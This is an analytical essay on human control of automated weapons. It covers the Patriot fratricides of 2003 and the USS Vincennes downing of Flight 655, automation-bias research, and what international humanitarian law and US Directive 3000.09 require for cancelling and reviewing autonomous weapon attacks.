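Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave very little time to respond. The Navy gave people a larger role, and several sailors help to identify each track on an Aegis ship. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty, but said that if time was short and the correct reply did not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

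### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

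The crew had about one minute to decide, enough for a 7-second response and even a 15-second consultation. Waiting might have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The system could also mislabel aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based the criteria for these missiles on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them.

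The crew was poorly equipped to check the label. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They could query aircraft using encrypted IFF but had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely. However, it also suspected that a power failure had disabled the Tornado's IFF, in which case the unencrypted codes may not have helped. The cockpit may have given no warning of such a failure.

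The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. These changes should reduce false labels, but they do not make a crew more likely to question those that remain.

### The US Navy F/A-18

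In April 2003, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The board's public summary omits how long the crew that shot down the F/A-18 had to act and what checks they could have made, and its full report is classified.

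Kahn and colleagues write that in at least some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. They quote another researcher's view that such a system, when operated by inadequately trained staff, is "de facto a fully automated system".

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. When friendly aircraft so outnumber missiles, even a very accurate system can be untrustworthy. If the software correctly labeled every real missile but mistook one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would produce 9 correct missile symbols and 41 false ones, so 82% of the symbols would be wrong. At one mistake in ten thousand sorties, about 31% would still be wrong. The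 real figures would depend on how many aircraft flew near a Patriot battery, but to judge a symbol, a crew needs to know how many friendly aircraft are nearby as well as how accurate the software is.

The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for safe return corridors for aircraft and repairs to the encrypted IFF, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

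Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real risks of military AI come from how people use it and sometimes rely on it too much. That explains only part of what went wrong with Patriot in 2003. The crews did rely on the system too much, but the identification friend or foe (IFF) and the classification criteria had failed before anyone looked at the screen.

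### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship had Aegis, and its sensor data were accurate. The crew misread them, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988):

| | What the ship's systems recorded | What the captain heard |
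|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing from take-off until the missiles hit | Descending |
| IFF | The code that the airport tower had assigned to the flight | The code of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor | Turning off its route to attack |

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision and had less than a minute to decide. Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship heeled over in a sharp turn at 30 knots.

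The F-14 code appeared only once, briefly. The operator had set the IFF equipment to listen at the distance of Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and had to move that setting by hand to follow the airliner. He may therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested the track might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the F-14 label.

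A petty officer then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own readout would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. Medical experts suggested that the petty officer's mistake was "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way rejects information that does not fit. The petty officer already believed that the aircraft was a fighter, and it was not answering the ship's warnings.

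Three other crew members also thought that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. Independent checks catch more errors. If each of two people misses an error 20% of the time, both miss it only 4% of the time when they check separately, but 20% of the time when the second person just repeats the first.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not settled the decision, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. Crowe was not neutral, since the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he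 had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its corridor. But his reasoning is plausible, because Rogers had several other grounds for suspicion. Rogers had also shown some restraint by holding fire at 20 miles, when he had permission to shoot.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the inquiry did not conclude this. Crowe noted that nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could identify types of aircraft, and that identifying them was still a matter for human judgement.

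Greater automation might not have saved the airliner. American instructions for the Gulf at the time treated all tracks from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Software applying that rule would also have labelled Flight 655 an enemy, even with accurate data. Crist ordered the instructions corrected.

### What experiments add

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake, according to Kahn and colleagues, who draw on work by the engineer Mary Cummings. People make errors of omission when they do nothing because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow the machine's wrong advice. The Patriot crews made errors of commission. An operator who watches an autonomous gun and trusts it to recognise farmers risks making an error of omission.

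In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest experiment with a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "extensive" testing and training or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

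Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Harder images raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Each extra correct answer in the practice rounds lowered it by about 1.1 points.

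People are right to change their answers in response to good advice, so Horowitz and Kahn also measured how accurately participants used the advice. Among those who had done badly during practice, accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

People changed their answers slightly more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing. Deferring to a trusted colleague can be as dangerous as deferring to software, as it was on the USS Vincennes.

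These results do not give the error rate of a trained crew. Participants were in no danger, could not kill anyone, and committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while a Patriot operator sees the software's label first. Horowitz and Kahn defend their sample by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, and they see no reason why soldiers would do it differently. But the Tornado inquiry found that the Army had trained its crews to trust Patriot, so they may have deferred to it more than untrained members of the public would. Online samples can show that a tendency exists across countries and what strengthens or weakens it, but measuring its strength in a particular crew requires testing that crew on its own equipment.

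Horowitz (2026), writing about nuclear stability, suggests that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. The experiment offers some support for this, although people with more background in AI may differ in other ways. Experience can also increase trust in automation. Kahn and colleagues list Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War among the reasons crews trusted it in 2003.

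Divided attention adds to the difficulty. Pilots in the NASA simulation did worse at their mission when they controlled several aircraft. Rogers also had to divide his attention. He kept his own display on the gunboats, which he considered the most immediate threat, and relied on others for the air picture.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Better displays are the most obvious remedy. The large screens on Vincennes could not show altitude in real time, so anyone checking the report had to look at a separate readout. Crowe recommended that designers consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and separating crucial information from the rest. This would have shown everyone the contradiction.

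A display can also show uncertainty. Instead of just a missile symbol, Patriot could have shown its crew that the track matched both an anti-radiation missile and an aircraft landing at a nearby base, and that they had not tried one of the two IFF codes. That would have given them something specific to check. A general warning probably helps much less. When Horowitz and Kahn described an AI as still in testing instead of extensively tested, participants were only 1.7 percentage points less likely to change their answers.

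More alerts can make an emergency worse. When an Air France airliner stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, a flurry of warnings made it very hard for the pilots to understand what was happening, according to Kahn and colleagues.

Training crews on failures is a cheaper remedy, and the case for it is strong, although the inquiries did not test it. If every missile symbol in an exercise represents a real missile, a crew that fires at all of them gets a perfect score. Exercises should therefore include false symbols, silent friendly aircraft and contradictory reports, and instructors should record how often crews recognise them. Crist also wanted battle simulations to measure how people perform under peak stress. Teaching people to be sceptical isn't enough, because Navy training already emphasised human judgement when Vincennes fired.

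Giving each operator fewer weapons or tasks should help with divided attention, but adding people does not automatically add a check. Rogers had put his best air-defence officer beside him as an adviser, leaving a less experienced officer in the adviser's usual post. Crist thought this removed a double check on the reports. To act as a check, a second person needs to look at the original data and have enough authority to hold fire.

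In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that as machines become more autonomous, the human role moves from control to command, in which a person sets the purpose and the acceptable risk and leaves the execution to others. Their argument is conceptual, and the Tornado case supports part of it. People had chosen the broad criteria, the rules of engagement and the flight routes long before the crew saw the symbol. But they had got several of these wrong, and the crew had the last chance to correct the mistakes.

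The remaining remedy is to hold fire by default. This alone would not have helped the Tornado because, according to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile. The crew would also have had to wait until the aircraft's path became clearer, for example by holding fire for the first 40 of their 60 seconds unless a second source confirmed the threat.

### What waiting costs the defenders

Waiting to fire can also lead to deaths. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying an incoming missile, and a crew that fires at once has time for a second shot if the first misses. The missile gets through 4% of the time. If the crew waits until it has time for only one shot, the missile gets through 20% of the time. Over nine missiles, that adds about 1.4 hits, and a single hit on a crowded barracks could kill far more people than the three who died in the two aircraft. The Defense Science Board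 considered at least eight of the nine engagements in Iraq successful, and none of those missiles caused casualties or damage.

In 1987, before Vincennes was in the Gulf, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked another American ship, USS Stark. Navy commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Crowe argued that Rogers could not have cleared up every ambiguity and still met his obligation to protect his crew.

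This is a good argument against slowing every shot, but not every shot needs the same rule. Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it was to fire at anti-radiation missiles only in self-defence. A commander could have kept the fast rule for ballistic missiles and required a pause or a second check for anti-radiation missiles. The Patriot crew would have borne most of the extra risk, since an anti-radiation missile would have been aimed at their own radar. The pause would probably have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, which Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile.

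## What the law requires when an attack must be stopped

Militaries write their own rules of engagement and can tighten or relax them, as Navy commanders did after the attack on USS Stark, but they cannot relax the limits set by international humanitarian law (IHL). Most of the limits that matter once an attack has started to go wrong are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not, but much of it binds them as customary law, which develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it.

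| Duty | Article | When it applies | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review whether a new weapon is lawful | 36 | While a state studies, develops, buys or adopts it | Partly disputed |
| Verify that the target is military | 57(2)(a)(i) | Planning and deciding on the attack | 16 |
| Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Planning and deciding on the attack | 17 |
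| Do not launch if the expected civilian harm is excessive | 57(2)(a)(iii) | Planning and deciding on the attack | 14 and 18 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 57(2)(b) | Until nobody can prevent the harm | 19 |
| Spare people who surrender or are incapacitated | 41 | Throughout | 47 |

The rule numbers come from the ICRC's study of customary law, which is influential but not binding.

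### Before the attack

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) explain in *Out of the Loop* that reviewers consider how the state intends to use the weapon and need not foresee every misuse. A munition can therefore pass its review and still be illegal to launch in a particular situation. A weapon fails the review if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires.

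States must repeat the review if a modification changes how the weapon works, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). An update that makes a drone search for a new target when it loses its link changes who selects the target, so the update needs a new review even if it is quick to install.

Schmitt and Thurnher consider the review of new weapons a customary duty, but they find no consensus on whether that duty extends to new methods of using them. Their example is a swarm that besieges a town by attacking every vehicle on its way in or out. A state outside the Protocol would have to review the drones but arguably not the siege plan. Türkiye told the United Nations talks that it would carry out reviews in accordance with its own obligations. It added that accepting the word "must" in the final report did not mean accepting those rules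 as custom, according to the United Nations transcript.

Article 57(2)(a) applies to each attack. Schmitt and Thurnher think an attacker may not send in an autonomous weapon alone if a scout drone would measurably improve identification and the attacker can spare one. They also conclude that the duty to choose the least harmful means forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, with the same chance of success and no significant extra risk to its operator.

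The attacker must then compare the expected civilian harm with the "concrete and direct" military advantage, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the law presumes they are. Schmitt and Thurnher read this as covering only doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, and suggest programmers could give the software a doubt threshold. Someone would have to set that threshold, possibly before knowing where the weapon will be used.

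### Cancelling or suspending the attack

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must be stopped if the target turns out to have special protection, as an ambulance does, or not to be a military objective. It must also be stopped if the target is military but the expected harm to civilians now looks excessive.

When the bus pulls up beside the military lorry, the lorry remains a lawful target, but the attacker must stop because the passengers' deaths would be excessive compared with the destruction of one lorry. This is an easy judgement with thirty passengers. If the bus is empty except for its driver and the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a city, the attack may be lawful. An operator may therefore have to weigh the harm as well as notice the bus. The 7-second response used in earlier examples doesn't include time for that, because it comes from pilots who only had to avoid another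 aircraft.

Suspending an attack can be enough to comply with the law. A robot's operator can hold fire until a civilian bus drives away, and a loitering munition with a working link can go back to circling. In the last few seconds before impact, a drone built to explode on its target can at best turn away and crash, and the duty to take constant care to spare civilians also applies to where it comes down.

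### What "feasible" means in an emergency

Several of these duties require an attacker to do everything feasible. Other weapons treaties define "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Schmitt and Thurnher treat it as a test of what a reasonable attacker would do. For example, the attacker need not send a scout drone if the likely improvement in identification does not justify the risk to the drone.

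The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to international law on cyber operations, notes that Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable" precautions for operations at sea or in the air, instead of the ordinary standard. The ordinary standard still applies to attacks from ships or aircraft on targets on land.

The duty to take feasible precautions still applies in an emergency, but what is feasible changes. A ship's crew with 17 seconds to stop eight fast missiles may lawfully skip a check that takes a minute, but it must still make a useful check that takes two seconds, such as reading whether a track is climbing or descending. Feasibility also depends on when people could have acted. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not load missing identification codes in the last minute before firing, but someone could have supplied them earlier.

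Additional Protocol I has no clause that lets governments suspend its rules in an emergency, as some human rights treaties do for certain rights, and its parties must respect it "in all circumstances". Military necessity does not create an exception either. Schmitt and Thurnher describe it as a principle underlying the whole body of law rather than a separate rule. They were answering campaigners who cited necessity as a further reason to consider autonomous weapons illegal, but the point also applies to a commander who cites it to excuse a violation. Terms such as "feasible" and "military advantage" already allow for military needs, so the commander can't count those needs again.

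### The dispute over weapons that nobody can recall

Lawyers disagree about how the duty to cancel an attack applies to a weapon with no link to its user. On one view, people can complete their precautions before they activate the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher call the commander's order to send the weapon into battle "the decisive juncture". By then, people have set its targets and limits, and Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the machine only applies those settings.

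The wording of the duty also supports this view. Article 57(2)(b) applies when it "becomes apparent" that something is wrong, and nothing becomes apparent to a crew that receives no information from its munition. The word "feasible" does not appear in the treaty clause, but it does appear in the customary version and in the ICRC's paraphrase of the clause, and recall is not feasible without a radio. Armies have fired shells and fire-and-forget missiles on this basis for decades. The journal article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction (2025)* likewise argues that critics misunderstand the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

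The opposing view is that a user who chooses a weapon that cannot report a change or obey a command has given up a duty that lasts throughout the attack. The ICRC argues that instructions given beforehand are not enough, because the duty to cancel continues, and that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse an attacker from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* similarly states that the parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. If the law allowed otherwise, an army could reduce its duties by buying weapons that report less information.

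States are also divided. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that at the March 2026 session of the talks, several states pressed for binding language on human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life. Türkiye, by contrast, understood the final text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had already authorised.

The two sides agree on more than first appears. The ICRC also treats an autonomous attack as beginning when the weapon is activated, because that is the last time a person can assess whether the strikes will be lawful. It compares activation to laying a mine, which triggers several legal duties long before anyone steps on it. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that an order to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after a human last programmed it.

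They also accept that the attacker must choose the less harmful weapon, so much of the dispute is about the choice made before launch. The lack of an abort function does not by itself breach the duty to cancel. But if the attacker could have used a weapon with an abort function and expected it to cause less harm, choosing one without it may breach Article 57(2)(a). The ICRC likewise argues only that the rules "may require" the weapon that can be aborted.

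Disagreement remains over cases where no better weapon is available. The ICRC wants the user to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, taking account of reasonably foreseeable changes. Schmitt and Thurnher ask whether the decision to launch was reasonable, which allows more risk. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and this is one reason it wants a new treaty.

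### Twenty seconds and two hours

Suppose a crew launches a munition it cannot contact after launch against a military lorry on an empty road. If the munition flies for 20 seconds, a bus at 50 km/h covers about 280 m in that time, so no bus at that speed can reach the lorry before impact if the crew can see that the road is clear for 280 m in both directions. If the munition flies for two hours, a bus that was 100 km away at launch could reach the lorry before impact.

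The risk that the crew's check goes out of date grows in the same way. If there is a 1% chance each minute that a civilian vehicle arrives near the target, the chance that at least one arrives is about 0.3% in 20 seconds and 70% in two hours. These figures assume steady traffic, but the difference between them would be large on almost any road.

A link would also be much more useful on the longer flight. If an abort takes 9.2 seconds, as in the earlier drone example, a link would let the crew of the fast munition act on a change during the first 10.8 seconds of its 20-second flight. The crew of the searching munition could act on a change at any time in its two-hour flight except the last 9.2 seconds. Without a link, each crew gives up that time to cancel.

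Both sides of the dispute could accept the 20-second attack if the crew made its checks just before launch. The two-hour search is hard to justify under either view if civilians can enter the area. It is easier to justify when the target is a warship in open sea or an isolated radar on closed military land.

Jamming complicates this conclusion, because a crew cannot use a link that the enemy has blocked. But the crew may have other feasible precautions. It could keep the munition outside the jammed area, where the link still works, and send it in for ten minutes at a time, with a fresh check before each entry. At the same rate of traffic, this reduces the chance that someone arrives after the last check from 70% to about 10%.

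The type of target also matters. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus is a military objective only because of its use, which can easily change in two hours, whereas a tank is a military objective by nature and will probably still be one two hours later. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Drafts of the Geneva text contained this limit, but it was gone by the final session.

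### People who surrender or are wounded

Article 41 forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article applies if the attacker recognises that a person is protected or should recognise it in the circumstances, so an operator who did not notice someone's raised hands may still have violated it.

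States do not agree on a single sign of surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among those that treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may also look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that using large numbers of such weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law separately forbids.

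If a munition's use is narrow enough, it could avoid part of this objection. A munition that attacks only uncrewed radars will never have to recognise a surrender. One that attacks tanks is a harder case, because the crew may be climbing out to surrender when it arrives. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that target people directly, so it would not cover the anti-tank munition.

Article 41(3) of the Protocol also covers prisoners whom nobody can collect. If unusual conditions of combat prevent their evacuation, the side that captured them must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. For a robot, that would mean holding fire while they leave and warning nearby drone pilots. Before accepting a surrender, the operator must make sure the robot is not set to continue defending if its link fails.

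### Who can cancel, and until when

Much of the debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which does not appear in the Protocol. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco writes in Just Security that people often consider the phrase vague, and asks who exercises control, when and under what limits. Article 57(2)(a) partly settles who, because it applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Protocol does not specify who has the duty to cancel an attack, so it makes sense to apply that duty to anyone in the chain who learns of the problem and can act on it.

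| Weapon | Who can cancel | Until when | What people must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous munition, no link | Whoever can stop the launch | Launch | Whether every strike it might foreseeably make would be lawful, and how it ends its search |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | A command just over 2 seconds before impact, over a short-range link | What the drone does if the link fails |
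| Combat robot, remote control | Operator | Before each burst | That it halts and holds fire without a link |
| Sentry gun, supervised mode | Supervisor | Before the gun fires, if the warning is long enough | Whether people who may surrender could enter the area |

The person who discovers the problem is often not the person listed in the table. If a scout sees the bus and the drone pilot doesn't, the army still has the information. The customary duty binds each party to the conflict, so the pilot's ignorance doesn't fully excuse an army that gives the scout no quick way to reach the pilot.

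Jamming can instead block commands before it blocks video. The pilot sees the bus and sends an abort, but the drone hits anyway. The pilot has probably not broken the duty to cancel, because cancelling was not feasible at that moment. But someone chose a drone that would continue without a link, and investigators would have to ask whether that choice was reasonable near a road used by buses.

Designers also have to make intervention possible. The ICRC argues that users need to be able to monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene, and deactivate it in time. Where they can't, the weapon needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it. But the ICRC does not accept that such features alone fulfil the duty to take precautions.

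### Responsibility after a wrongful strike

Suppose the munition that searched for two hours destroys a civilian bus because its software misidentified the bus as a lorry. The crew wanted to hit only military vehicles.

The operator who launched the attack has probably not committed a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, directing an attack at civilians is a crime only if it is intentional, and launching a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker knows that the harm will be clearly excessive. The Statute does not list failure to take precautions as a war crime in itself, although an army can punish it under its own military law.

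The commander's criminal liability depends on what the commander knew. If the commander knew that buses would fill the road during the search and that the software would attack them, the commander was aware that deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events, which the Rome Statute treats as intent regarding those deaths. A careful commander surprised by a hidden fault committed no crime.

If a commander knew that the software sometimes confused buses with lorries and launched anyway, whether that was a crime might depend on the court. In the Galić case in 2003, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. In the Bemba case in 2009, a chamber of the International Criminal Court held that the Rome Statute's general rule on intent excludes recklessness.

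Legal responsibility for shooting surrendering soldiers also depends on what the operator knew. An operator who sees three soldiers with raised arms and shoots them has committed a war crime. One who should have noticed the raised arms but didn't may have breached Article 41 of the Protocol, but the corresponding grave breach requires knowledge that the person was protected.

Commanders can also be responsible for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a crime by people under the commander's control, and a machine cannot commit one. Prosecutors would have to base their case on the commander's own decision to use the weapon.

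Under Article 91, a party to the conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, whether or not any individual is proven to have committed a crime. It must, where appropriate, pay compensation for violations, but someone must still show that the law was broken. If the army took every feasible precaution and the munition failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be no violation and no legal right to compensation. States sometimes pay anyway. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability.

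### The "responsibility gap"

Critics argue that autonomous weapons make these difficulties so great that nobody may answer for a death. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, warns that courts may be unable to establish the mental element of a crime when a weapon behaves unpredictably. Nobody would then be criminally liable, even though the event outwardly looked like a crime. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that no single actor understands or controls the system's decisions well enough to be culpable. Human Rights Watch and two other campaigning organisations also warned of eroding accountability in November 2026.

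One reply is that people remain responsible for the decision to launch. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that those who program the weapon or send it into a particular environment must judge its likely effects. The ICRC likens using a weapon to blind firing, which is an indiscriminate attack, if the user cannot understand or predict the weapon's effects. On this reasoning, a commander who didn't know what the weapon would do should not have launched it and can't use that ignorance as a defense.

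This reply works well for finding a breach of the law but less well for convicting someone of a crime, because a court can rule a launch unreasonable without finding that the commander intended to kill civilians.

Another reply is that the gap already exists. People approved the shot at Flight 655, and no member of the crew was convicted of a crime. International criminal law generally does not punish honest mistakes, whoever or whatever selected the target. But the critics are right that autonomy could widen the gap. A bad strike may result from small errors by the engineer who trained the software, the officer who loaded the target profile months later and the commander who set the search area, and each error may have looked reasonable on its own.

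GIGA goes too far in claiming that IHL cannot assign responsibility when autonomous weapons commit unlawful acts, because the state can still be responsible. The stronger argument is that state responsibility may not punish or deter individuals, since a ministry may pay compensation while everyone who made the bad decisions keeps their job. Armies could reduce that problem by naming one officer to approve the weapon, its settings and its area of use together, and giving that officer enough information to refuse.

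### The records an investigator needs

The inquiry into Flight 655 could correct the crew's account only because USS Vincennes had recorded its sensor data. The Protocol doesn't list the records an army must keep, but commanders must prevent and report breaches, which they can't do well without knowing what their weapons did. The ICRC said the draft that states took into the final Geneva session required traceability and explainability, and it wanted to keep those requirements.

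| Weapon | Records to keep | What they help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous munition | Software version, target profile, search area, time limits, dated images of the area, name of the person who ordered the launch | What the commander knew and could have foreseen |
| Semi-autonomous drone | Video as the operator saw it, image and time of lock-on, commands sent and received, link quality, lost-link setting | Who selected the target, and whether an abort was still possible |
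| Combat robot | Firing mode and changes to it, log-ins, camera and sound recordings, times of fire and stop commands, confirmations from the gun | Whether a person approved each burst, and whether the gun obeyed |

An autonomous munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so the crew has to keep a copy of its settings on the ground. Those settings show what the munition could attack but not what it hit, so investigators also need images of the site from another source. If the munition has a data link, it can transmit its last camera image and the stored pattern that the image matched.

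In judging a drone operator's decision, the video on the operator's screen matters more than the sharper recording in the camera. The recording may clearly show a bus that was only a few blurred pixels on the screen. An investigator who sees only the recording could blame an operator who had no way to recognise the bus.

The clocks in the drone and the control station must also agree. In the earlier example, the operator's last chance to abort comes just over 2 seconds before impact. If the clocks differ by 2 seconds, an investigator may misjudge whether the operator sent the command in time.

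A robot's log needs to record each burst of fire as well as each password entry. The army should also store the logs where the crew cannot alter them. An outside investigator may still have trouble getting them, because the state that holds them may also have to pay compensation.

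## Approval rules and their exceptions for urgent defence

Officials usually decide which of a weapon's actions its crew can stop, and what records the weapon keeps, years before anyone fires it. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 governs these decisions. It requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons twice, exempts others, and allows a waiver for urgent military need.

### What the two reviews check

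Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development starts: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Early prototypes don't need the first approval, because formal development begins only after engineers have settled a preliminary design. But a unit can't use a prototype in war without the second approval, even as an experiment, because "fielding" covers any operational use.

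Before development, the officials check that the design allows people to exercise appropriate judgement, accounts for risks to non-targets and keeps engagements within the time and area the commander intends. The developers also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the officials check that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and have shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The operators also need adequate training, and lawyers must have finished their review.

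None of these checks requires an abort command, so senior approval does not mean that anyone can stop the weapon in flight. A munition like Harpy, which has no data link, could pass if its timer and search area kept it within the commander's intentions.

According to Breaking Defense (2023), the current version turns the vague 2012 process into one officials can follow, with a flow chart and a working group but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this version an inadequate response to the risks. The two assessments are compatible, because officials following a clear procedure can still approve a weapon that critics would ban.

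### Which weapons need senior review

Here is how the American rules would apply to weapons from earlier sections, some of which belong to other countries:

| Weapon and intended use | Senior reviews | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy, searching for radars | Both | It selects its own targets, in order to attack |
| Brimstone, only for armour the crew has selected | None | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that continues to its selected target if the link fails | None | Semi-autonomous |
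| The same drone, if it is meant to hunt for a new target | Both | It has an autonomous mode |
| Robot whose operator chooses each target | None | Semi-autonomous at most |
| Supervised sentry gun that selects people | Both | People are not materiel |
| Supervised gun defending a crewed ship from missiles | None | Exempt as local defence |
| Supervised gun defending an uncrewed vehicle from missiles | None | Exempt as defence of an uncrewed vehicle |

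A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the reviews unless its autonomous use is exempt. A sentry gun like the Super aEgis II would therefore need them even if every buyer kept it in the mode in which a person must fire it. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some jammers, are exempt.

Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying weapons. Acquisition rules must also require a written explanation of why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. An assessor should ask for this document, which ought to state the weapon's intended use.

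### The exemption for urgent defence

The exemption for local defence covers operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons may defend installations with personnel or platforms with people on board, and they may select only materiel (equipment such as missiles, vehicles and aircraft) as targets. The argument for the exemption is that if one person had to approve each shot against the eight fast missiles, most of them would not be fired on in time.

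Limiting targets to materiel excludes guns that select people, but people can still be in danger because a crewed aircraft counts as materiel. The Tornado that an American Patriot shot down in 2003 would have been a permissible type of target, although its crew were allies.

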